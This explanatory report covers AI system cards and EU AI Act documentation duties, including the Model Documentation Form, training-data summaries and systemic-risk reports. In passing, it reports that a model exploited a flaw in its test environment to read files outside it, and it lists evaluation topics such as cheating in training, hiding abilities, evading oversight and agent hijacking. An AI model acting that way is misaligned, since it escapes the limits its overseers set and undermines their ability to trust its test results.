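# System cards and AI model documentation: what the EU requires and what companies have promised the UK

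## What model cards and system cards are, and what can oblige a company to write one

A model card is a short document that describes an AI model's uses, training, test results and limits. A system card is a longer document about a model as released, covering the safety tests the company ran, the safeguards it put around the model and the risks it knows of. The American developers Anthropic and OpenAI publish system cards for their major models. EU law requires documents about such models under other names, and companies must give most of them to a regulator or to business customers, so a company can publish a thorough system card and still be in breach. The United Kingdom has no such law and relies on pledges, chiefly those companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.

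### From two pages to two hundred

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2018 paper that later writers usually date to 2019, when it was formally published. They wanted people to compare models on ethics, inclusion and fairness as well as on the usual accuracy scores. They intended the cards for developers and prospective users, and also for policy makers and regulators, who could learn from them what to ask about a model.

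Their template has nine sections, according to *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023): model details, intended use, factors that could affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) explains that "model details" covers facts such as the version, release date, licence and contact information, while "ethical considerations" includes sensitive data and the risks the developers foresaw. The template's distinctive feature was its breakdown of results by group. According to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021), Mitchell and colleagues wanted separate scores for cultural, demographic and phenotypic groups (people who share visible traits such as skin tone), and for combinations of groups, with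 reasons for the choice. The whole document was meant to be one or two pages long.

That length suited the two example models, a detector of smiles in photographs and a classifier of toxic comments, because each did one job. The practice spread widely among people who share models online. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 cards and found that a card had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. By then there were web tools for filling in a card and school lessons on how to write one.

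Large language models are hard to document in a model card, because nobody can list everything they will do. OpenAI called its safety document for GPT-4 a system card in March 2023, and other developers took up the term. The word "system" fits because companies sell a model together with filters, standing instructions and rules about who gets access, which can make the same model more or less dangerous. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic's two top products, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, are one model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

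Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, is more than 200 pages long. Its contents list shows roughly what system cards now cover.

| Part of the card | Pages (about) | Subject matter |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 3 | Training data and process, crowd workers, usage policy, outside testers |
| Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations | 31 | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, risk from misaligned behaviour |
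| Cyber | 14 | Finding and exploiting software flaws; how well the safeguards hold |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias, elections |
| Agentic safety | 13 | Misuse of AI agents; hidden instructions that hijack an agent |
| Alignment assessment | 49 | Honesty, cheating in training, hiding abilities, evading oversight |
| Model welfare assessment | 27 | The model's apparent preferences and distress |
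| Capabilities | 40 | Scores in coding, science, office work and other fields |
| Appendix | 5 or more | Interview questions; a list of blocked websites for one test |

The Responsible Scaling Policy in the second row is Anthropic's rulebook for catastrophic risks. Under this policy, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Some of the card is unflattering. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", and it reported that an external tester had seen the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it. However, Anthropic did most of the testing itself. The account of training data and process, which includes one of the nine subjects in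 the 2019 template, takes up less than a page.

Version 5.2 came two months later. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) went through its card by section number, and the order of the safety chapters had hardly changed. That order is one company's habit, and no outside body decides what a system card contains. The name is also used loosely. In February 2026 Anthropic corrected "model card" to "system card" on one page of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, but the changelog that records the correction also mentions "the Opus 4.5 model card".

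### The terms EU law uses instead

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, does not require companies to write a "model card" or a "system card", and its binding duties use other terms. Recital 89, in the preamble, encourages developers of free and open-source AI tools to adopt practices such as model cards, but recitals create no obligations.

They apply to the **general-purpose AI model**, a model that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many products. The model behind Claude Fable and Claude Mythos is one, but the smile detector of 2018 would not be, however many people used it.

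The **provider** is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing on the market means making the model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether for money or free (the exact scope of that phrase is disputed). Article 2, in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act (2026), covers providers established inside or outside the EU. Anthropic, a San Francisco company, names Anthropic Ireland, Limited in its system card as the provider of its general-purpose models in the European Economic Area.

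A **downstream provider** builds someone else's model into its own AI system. For example, a software firm in Lyon might sell a contract-checking tool that runs on Claude. The firm did not train the model and cannot inspect it, but it has to answer to its customers, and perhaps to regulators, for what the tool does. It therefore needs technical information that the general public would have little use for, which is one reason EU documentation rules cover more than one audience.

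The heaviest duties fall on providers of a **model with systemic risk**, the Act's most demanding class. The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would do that much work in about twelve days, so a developer training a large model has to keep count. The threshold is a rough proxy for capability, and the provider can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also put a model below the threshold into the class, and it can change the threshold. Reliable counts of the models above it are hard to find. The website Tech Jack Solutions attributed a figure of more than 30 in May 2026 to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, but had put the number at about 12 only weeks earlier, which looks more like a change in counting than a burst of new models.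 A company's behaviour is a safer source for an example. Anthropic has a written procedure for assessing and limiting "systemic risk" and applied it to Fable 5.1.

The **AI Office**, part of the European Commission, handles supervision. For example, it can ask Anthropic directly how it assessed the model's potential for helping with cyberattacks, without going through a national regulator. Since 2 August 2026, it has also had sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for supervising AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as Anthropic's Claude chat application.

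### Statute, code and pledge

A company may write a safety document because the law requires it to. The AI Act binds every provider within its scope, and the Commission can fine those that ignore it.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, finished in July 2025, is voluntary, and a provider signs it to show that it meets the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act and show by other means that it does. The Code matters in practice because it is far more detailed than the Act about what to write and when to send it. But a provider that departs from the Code breaks the law only if it also fails to meet the Act, and much argument about "what the EU requires" comes from confusing the two.

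Companies also make public pledges. The Seoul commitments are the main example for the UK. The EU has the AI Pact, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes as a voluntary initiative inviting companies to comply with the Act's key obligations. A company that breaks a pledge may face embarrassment, hostile questions from legislators and a loss of trust, but it does not face a fine for the breach.

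One document can meet several of these obligations at once. In the Fable 5.1 card, the tests for dangerous capabilities follow the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic commits to testing its models regularly and publishing the findings. The card also refers to a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to record how it meets outside rules, and names two of those rules, a Californian statute and the EU's Code of Practice. An outside reader would struggle to tell which of the card's 200 pages Anthropic had to write for a regulator.

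### What "before deployment" can mean

Campaigners, companies and legislators all talk about safety documentation "before deployment", and they can mean quite different things by it.

People who say a model has a system card may mean only that the provider has a finished document on its own servers by the day of release, which nobody outside has seen. This is still useful, because a company that must write down its tests has to run them, and an investigator can later ask for the file. They may mean that an authority has the document, so that officials know about the risks by the time customers start using the model. This does not imply approval, since the authority may lack the power or time to stop the release. Or they may mean that the public can read the document, which lets researchers, journalists and rival companies check the claims the company chose to leave in.

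None of these guarantees the others. A company can send a regulator a full report and publish nothing, or post a long system card on its website without sending authorities the details they would need.

A company may test a model before release but publish the results only when the model comes out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra announces the model's release on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) bears the same date, so the public had no time to study the card first. Six days later OpenAI revised the card to clarify how its tests related to the model's behaviour in new situations and to say more about the limits of that work. The revisions may well have improved the card, but anyone who decided to use the model on the first day relied on the earlier version. Anthropic describes the tests in its own card as "pre-deployment evaluations", which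 specifies when the testing took place but not when anyone outside the company could read the results.

We can compare documentation duties by what the company must write, who receives it, by when, and what happens if it is missing. For an ordinary system card, the company decides what goes in. The public receives it, usually on release day, though the AI Act sets no date for it. The Act also sets no penalty for failing to publish a system card, so a company that doesn't publish one is in breach only if it has also failed to produce something the Act does require.

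### The dates, and what the 2026 amendment changed

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but it applies in stages. Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, as the law firm Cooley notes in its guide to the timetable. The Commission gained the power to enforce them, including by fines, on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

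A model's release date therefore makes a large difference. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for neglecting them. Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026, when both the duties and the enforcement powers were in force. As of December 2026, the provider of a model that went on sale in the EU in the spring of 2025 still has about eight months left to comply.

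A substantial rewrite of the Act left these dates unchanged. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the enforcement powers were due to begin. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. The preamble gives late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as the reasons. Those problems concerned high-risk systems, and the regulation postponed only the rules for those systems.

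The official wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), confirms this. It amends Article 113, which holds the timetable, but not point (b), which sets the August 2025 date. Article 111 gains a new paragraph and a revised one, but paragraph 3, which sets the 2027 deadline for older models, is unchanged. Article 101 on fines and the articles and annexes that set out the documentation duties are also unchanged. The Omnibus did create a deadline of 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market to mark the images, sound, video and text they generate, but this deadline does not apply to safety reports.

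The Omnibus changed only Article 56(6), on codes of practice, in the chapter on general-purpose models. The Commission now judges whether a code adequately covers the Act's duties, after taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit. It must publish its assessment. The Commission can no longer approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU, so signing the Code of Practice remains voluntary.

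## The documentation every general-purpose AI provider must produce in the EU

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep a technical file for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Only the summary has to be public, so a company whose model is below the systemic-risk class can comply without publishing any safety test results.

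### The four duties in Article 53(1)

In the official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, point (a) requires the provider to draw up a technical file, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Unless one of them requests it, the provider doesn't have to show the file to anyone outside the company.

*Annex XI* sets the minimum contents. Section 1, which applies to every provider, requires basic facts about the model: its intended tasks, the kinds of AI system it can go into, the acceptable use policy, the release date and distribution methods, the architecture, the number of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the formats of inputs and outputs, and the licence. The provider must also explain how it made the model, including the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, where the data came from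 and how it was selected, checks for unsuitable or biased data, the computing power used, and known or estimated energy consumption. All of this applies "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so a small developer can presumably write less, although the Act doesn't specify how much less.

Point (b) concerns downstream providers, and the European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum information that model providers must give them. Much of it repeats Annex XI. The list also covers how the model works with outside hardware and software, and the maximum size of an input, so a firm can check whether a 300-page contract will fit. It leaves out energy use, computing power and the reasons for design choices.

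Annex XII sets only the minimum. Article 53 also requires that the information give downstream providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and let them meet their own duties under the Act, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The firm in Lyon that sells a contract-checking tool could argue that it needs to know how often the model misreads a clause, even though Annex XII does not list error rates.

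Point (c) requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rights holders' refusals to let others mine their work for data. Point (d) requires them to publish a summary of the content used for training, for which the AI Office supplies a template.

### The Model Documentation Form

The annexes are terse and don't make clear how much a company should write under "design specifications". Oliver and Bommasani (2025), who led the working group on the Transparency Chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, turned points (a) and (b) into three measures and a form. By the time a signatory places a model on the market, it must have documented everything listed on the form, using either the form itself or its own layout. The result is its Model Documentation.

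The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has three columns of tick-boxes that show who may receive each item. The table below groups the fields that have the same recipients.

| Part of the form | Fields | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General information | Provider's legal name; model name; worldwide and EU release dates; any earlier models it modifies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
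| General information | Evidence that the model is authentic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model properties | Architecture; types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model properties | Main design specifications, with reasons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model properties | Maximum input size | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model properties | Number of parameters | Figure | Range | Range |
| Distribution and licences | Existing channels and levels of access; the licence itself | Yes | Yes | No |
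| Distribution and licences | Channels and licence types open to downstream providers | No | No | Yes |
| Distribution and licences | Extra assets on offer, such as training code | Yes | No | Yes |
| Use | Acceptable use policy; intended or restricted uses; suitable or unsuitable AI systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use | Technical means of integration; hardware; software | No | No | Yes |
| Training process | Stages and methods; reasons for the main choices | Yes | Yes | No |
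| Data | Types; provenance; cleaning and other processing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data | How the provider obtained and selected it; scope; checks for unsuitable sources; checks for bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data | Number of data points | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Computing | Training time | Days | Range | No |
| Computing | Amount of computation | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
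| Computing | Method of measurement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Energy | Energy for training; computation for a sample task; methods of measurement | Yes | Yes | No |

National authorities receive several figures in less precise form than the AI Office does, probably to protect commercial secrets. A rival that knew the exact sizes of a model and its training data could work out a good deal about how the developer made the model.

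Suppose Brackwater, an invented company in Leeds, sells access to Heron, a text model with 12 billion parameters that it trained on 6.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb, so training Heron took about 6 × (1.2 × 10^10) × (6.2 × 10^12), or 4.5 × 10^23 operations. That is less than a twentieth of the 10^25 threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk. Part of Brackwater's form might look like this.

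| Field | AI Office receives | National authorities receive | Downstream providers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 1.2 × 10^10 | 5 to 15 billion | 5 to 15 billion |
| Intended uses | Drafting, summarising and translating business documents | The same | The same |
| Means of integration | Nothing | Nothing | Online interface; Python library, version 3 |
| Data provenance | Web crawling, public datasets, synthetic data | The same | The same |
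| Number of data points | 6.2 × 10^12 tokens | 6 × 10^12 tokens | Nothing |
| Checks for unsuitable sources | Blocklist of 40,000 websites; filter for names with addresses | The same | Nothing |
| Checks for bias | Count of male and female pronouns near 60 job titles; no rebalancing | The same | Nothing |
| Training time | 25 days; 13,000 Nvidia H100 days | Less than 1 month | Nothing |
| Computation | 4.5 × 10^23 operations | 10^23 operations | Nothing |
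| Energy for training | 310 megawatt-hours | The same | Nothing |

### Who can see the file, and how quickly

Brackwater must be ready to hand over the items in the authorities' columns, but it does not send them to the AI Office when it launches Heron. The Office has to request specific items, state the legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what is strictly necessary for its task at that time. Under Oliver and Bommasani's text, the signatory must then supply the latest version within the period set in the request.

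National authorities request the documentation through the AI Office. For example, if a French regulator is checking a recruitment tool that another company built on Heron, it asks the AI Office, which asks Brackwater. The Code specifically mentions this case, in which one company makes a high-risk system and another makes the model. National authorities may rarely need to make these requests before December 2027, because the main rules for high-risk systems have been postponed. Everyone who receives the information must keep trade secrets confidential and store the file securely.

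According to the notes on the form, signatories should give downstream providers the items meant for them without waiting for a request. Signatories must also publish contact details for requesting more. If a downstream provider needs more information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act, the signatory must supply it within a reasonable time, and no later than 14 days after the request except in exceptional circumstances. The signatory can still withhold trade secrets. The 14-day limit comes from the Code, and the Act sets no such deadline for providers that have not signed.

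Signatories must update the file when the model changes and keep old versions until 10 years after they placed the model on the market. If Brackwater revised the file in Heron's ninth year on the market, it would therefore need to keep the old version for only about another year. During that time, an investigator looking into an accident could compare what the company wrote before the accident with what it wrote afterwards.

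Oliver and Bommasani encourage signatories to consider publishing some or all of the file, but nothing obliges them to.

### How little of it concerns safety

Most of the longer fields have a recommended length, from 20 words for the architecture to 400 for the training process. A provider that followed these recommendations would write about 3,000 words, while Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 has more than 200 pages.

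Two of the fields deal directly with preventing harm. One, with a recommended length of up to 400 words, covers any steps the provider took to find unsuitable data, such as child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, and personal data that is unlawful to process. The other, with a recommended length of 200 words, covers any measures against identifiable biases. Together they make up a fifth of the recommended text. The acceptable use policy and the descriptions of intended uses and unsuitable systems also relate to safety, and a provider might mention safety training among its methods.

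However, the form's two fields on harmful data and bias cover what went into the model, and no field covers how the model behaves. Brackwater would not have to record on the form whether Heron gives instructions for making a bomb, how often it invents legal cases, or how easily users can get around its restrictions. Downstream providers also don't automatically receive the two fields, although a firm building a recruitment tool would clearly want the one on bias.

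Annex XI has the same gap. Evaluation results and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, appear only in Section 2, which applies to models with systemic risk. Yet Article 53(1)(a) describes every general-purpose model's technical file as including its testing process and "the results of its evaluation". A provider that only filled in the form could therefore satisfy Section 1 of the annex but arguably not the article. Under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the AI Office can request additional information that it needs for its work. Brackwater would be wise to keep its test results with the form.

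Small models arguably need little documentation. Heron is far less capable than Claude Fable, and many of the harms it could do depend on the product someone builds with it. The AI Act addresses those harms through its rules for high-risk systems, but these rules have been postponed, so for now the Act requires little written safety evidence either for Heron or for a recruitment tool that runs on it. The Commission could narrow the gap without new legislation, because Article 53(6) lets it amend both annexes in response to technological developments.

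### Open models, modified models and foreign providers

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to produce the technical file or the information for downstream providers. To qualify under Article 53(2), the licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the parameters and information on the model's architecture and usage. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence for research only, or one that excludes companies with very many users, does not qualify. The exemption makes some sense for the downstream information (Annex XII), since downstream providers can inspect an open model themselves. It is harder to justify for documentation of the training process, because the published parameters do not reveal what data a company used or filtered out.

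Open-source providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a developer that releases a very large open model must produce the full documentation.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the many companies that adapt someone else's model do not automatically take on a provider's duties. Under the July 2025 guidelines, a company becomes the provider of the modified model if its modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For Heron, that threshold would be about 1.5 × 10^23 operations. The firm in Lyon would remain a downstream provider if it adapted Heron to French contract law with 10^20 operations, roughly 1,500 times fewer.

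A modifier often doesn't know how much computation the original model took. In that case, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 otherwise. The guidelines generally treat a model that can generate text as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations. A company whose modification exceeds the threshold has to document only that modification, and it names the original model in the form.

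This test is easy to apply and spares thousands of small firms from having to produce documentation they could not complete. But it is a poor guide to safety, because a company can undo much of the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests with a tiny fraction of the original computation, and doing so would not make it a provider under the test.

Article 54 of the Act also requires providers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before they place a model on the EU market. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical file, keeps a copy for 10 years after the model's launch, and answers the AI Office's requests. If it believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and inform the AI Office. Brackwater, which is in Leeds, would need a representative unless Heron were open-source under the conditions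 above. Anthropic instead names its Irish company as the provider.

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* concludes from the questions the AI Office sent to providers in August 2026 that the office appears to expect these preparations to be complete. Mätzler, who wrote it, is a lawyer for general-purpose AI providers, so he has seen the process firsthand, but he also has a business interest in companies appointing representatives.

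### The template for the training content summary

Lawmakers wanted the summary to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest protect their rights. Under Recital 107, quoted in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and take account of trade secrets.

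In the template, the provider identifies itself and the model, gives the model's EU release date, and ticks a size range for each type of data. It then lists its sources under separate headings: public datasets, private datasets that it licensed or otherwise obtained, material gathered by its crawlers (programs that collect web pages), users' data, and synthetic data (data generated by AI models). The last part covers how the provider respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content.

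The European think tank Open Future, which had proposed its own blueprint, responded to the template in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*. It welcomed the coverage of every stage of training, from the first pass over web text to the final tuning of behaviour, but objected to the broad size ranges. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so Brackwater would tick the same box for Heron as a company that had used one five-thousandth as much text.

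The most demanding item requires the provider to list the top 10 percent of the internet domains it crawled, measured by how much content it took from each. A crawl of ten million domains would yield a list of one million. Smaller companies can list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. This is also the item a newspaper or forum would most like to see. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the item's scope soon after the template came out.

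According to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, the AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the summary template correctly but will not check individual works. Even if the summary is complete, an author who suspects that a company used their book must still prove it in a national court.

### How well companies have filled it in

The leading developers were slow to publish summaries after the duty began in August 2025. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quoted the model card for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which described the training data in a short passage too vague for a rights holder to use. The sources it listed included user data, datasets that Google "acquires or generates in the course of its business operations", and synthetic data.

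*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) assessed five summaries. Four passed, including those for Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, and SmolLM, from the open-source company Hugging Face. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. The paper found no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement in August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, had found 39 by 7 August. By early December its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80, and the lab had graded 64 of them for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to protect their rights. These are some of its grades.

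| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Kolibri-1 | Aleph Alpha | A+ | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

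AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) explains the low grades. No provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template has a field for them. Most providers said they used Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but did not say which edition, so publishers could not check whether their pages were included. Some companies, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, which makes it hard for website owners to block them.

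Some of the wording was vague. Anthropic said that "some data" had been collected up to a given date. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method for filtering illegal content, so readers cannot tell whether it did so for the model in question. xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material in its section on illegal content. This omission directly concerns safety, and it is one of the few that the public could detect from a document the AI Act requires.

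The summaries were also hard to find. AIAL's researchers found some almost by accident, and OpenAI had put its own on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation. Google published one document for a whole family of models, even when the models and their training differed significantly. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries within a family, which AIAL counted in their favour.

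By December the tracker also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none the lab could find. Fourteen were Google's, and another was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. AIAL calls this analysis preliminary, and some cases may have an innocent explanation. In August, for instance, it found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol was only a modest variation on Luna, one summary might cover both. In the summer, MiniMax was the only Chinese company with a summary the lab could find, but the lab has since found summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

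The grades are one team's judgement, based on its own method, and have no legal force. But the underlying observations are easy to check, and journalists have described a similar pattern. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August 2026 that many developers had given few or no details about their training data, and that the Commission had contacted those that had not published a form.

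### Why companies hold back

xAI has set out its reasons in court, though about a different law. A Californian statute has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data since January 2026. xAI argues that this forces it to reveal trade secrets, in breach of the US Constitution's Fifth Amendment, and compels it to speak, in breach of the First. According to Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, a federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026 and xAI is appealing. The free-speech argument has no direct counterpart in the AI Act, but the trade-secret argument carries over easily.

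Observers have suggested other motives. Orr points to copyright lawsuits, which give companies a reason to be vague about what they collected, and the Law Society of Ireland notes that a disclosure in Europe could expose a provider to claims elsewhere. If a company lists a newspaper's website among its largest sources, the newspaper could use that as evidence in a lawsuit. Blankvoort and colleagues suspected in March that companies were also taking advantage of the year in which the duty applied but the Commission could not enforce it. The rush of summaries around August fits this suspicion, but their continued vagueness suggests that enforcement dates were only part of the explanation.

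Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small teams can complete the template, wealthy companies can too. This is persuasive about the cost of the paperwork but less so about secrecy, because a public research project such as Apertus has little commercial advantage to protect and already aims to disclose what it used. Commercial developers with good grades are a better test. Aleph Alpha, a German company, received an A+ for transparency, and the image-model company Bria AI received a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Both have rivals and sell their models, though neither competes at the level of OpenAI or Google, where knowledge of the training data may be worth more.

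## What the EU safety report on the most advanced models must contain

Providers of models with systemic risk must do everything Article 53 requires and also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Their documentation must cover how the model behaves, which the Model Documentation Form leaves out. The Act describes this extra documentation in a few lines, and most of the detail comes from the Code of Practice. Signatories to the Code commit to writing a standing Safety and Security Framework and a Safety and Security Model Report for each model.

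### What the Act itself requires

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely through the products built on them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

Article 55(1), as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, sets out four duties. Under point (a), the provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing. Point (b) requires it to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that arise during development. Under point (c), it must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Point (d) requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and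 its physical infrastructure.

Section 2 of *Annex XI* adds three items to the technical file. First, the provider must describe its evaluation strategies in detail, including the results, the criteria and metrics, and its method for finding the model's limitations. Second, where applicable, it must describe its adversarial testing and any adaptations of the model, such as fine-tuning. Third, also where applicable, it must explain how the system's software components fit together.

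The Model Report comes from the Code's Safety and Security Chapter (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025); neither Article 55 nor Annex XI mentions it. It gives the AI Office an account of the risks without the Office having to ask. Serious incidents are the only thing Article 55(1) requires a provider to report to the Office unprompted.

Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply, until a European standard is available. Those that don't must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. The best-known case is Meta, which had said it would not sign the Code, as noted by CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Such a company can choose its own format, but according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the Code still informs the Commission's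 assessment of the alternatives.

### The Framework

The Framework describes how a company manages systemic risk in all its models, and the Model Report shows how the company applied those methods to one model. Measure 1.1, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a high-level description of the company's processes and some more specific commitments.

The most important concern risk tiers. For each systemic risk it identifies, a signatory must define tiers that rest on the model's capabilities and that it can measure, including at least one that the model has not reached. It can use other criteria for a risk that doesn't suit tiers, but not for the four risks that every signatory must assess:

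- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

Anthropic judged Fable 5.1's help with known chemical and biological weapons separately from its help with new ones. In the Code's terms, the model had reached one tier but not the next.

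The Framework must state what safeguards each tier requires and how the company uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, with its assumptions and uncertainties. For example, a company might give a 60 percent chance of reaching its next cyber tier by mid-2027, and explain which trend in test scores it extrapolated to get that figure. This is probably the most valuable forecast the AI Office receives, because it tells the Office about a model before the model exists.

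Companies choose their own level of acceptable risk. CSET argued that setting it in advance at least prevents them from adjusting it to suit a particular release, but a signatory can still revise its Framework between releases. Each revision needs a changelog explaining how and why the text changed, and the AI Office gets the new version, so it would be hard for a company to loosen a tier unnoticed before a launch.

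The Framework also covers when the company runs lighter tests during development, any influence that governments or other outsiders have on its decisions, and who inside the company is responsible for managing risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the commitment on responsibility using its wording, purpose and related law, and turns the result into a checklist. A similar study of Commitment 7, which governs the Model Report, would be very useful, but none seems to have appeared.

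### Describing the model and justifying the release

Under Measure 7.1, the Model Report begins with a high-level description of the model's architecture, training and capabilities. It also covers what the model tends to do (its propensities) and what its circumstances allow it to do (its affordances), such as using tools or controlling machines. The company must explain how the model differs from its other models on the market. If it offers several versions of the model, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos, it must describe how their risks and safeguards differ.

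The company must also specify how it intends the model to behave. The specification must include the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics it should refuse, and the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything). A link to a published document is enough. Officials can then distinguish a model that is malfunctioning from one that is behaving as its developer intended.

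The description of past and expected use also covers use inside the company. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this includes using the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. (Whether the Act applies to a model that never leaves the company is a separate dispute.) If a company uses one model to grade the safety tests of the next, the AI Office should learn about it from the Model Report. This matters because a blind spot in the older model could hide a fault in the newer one.

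The central part of the report, set out in Measure 7.2, is a detailed justification of why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Signatories have committed not to proceed with a model unless they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The justification must include safety margins, in case the model improves after testing, the tests failed to bring out its full abilities, or users evade its safeguards.

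Suppose a company sets a cyber tier at 50 successes in 100 hacking exercises, and its new model succeeds in 46. If users of its earlier models typically got six more successes than the company's own testers did, the realistic figure is 52, and the company should treat the model as having reached the tier. The Code requires a margin appropriate for the risk but doesn't specify its size, so two companies could reach different conclusions from the same score.

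The company must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. In the hacking example, one condition might be that someone publishes a cheap method for removing the model's refusals. If that happens, the company must update the report. Finally, it must describe how it made the decision to proceed, and whether outsiders, including independent evaluators, influenced it.

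### Test results and safeguards

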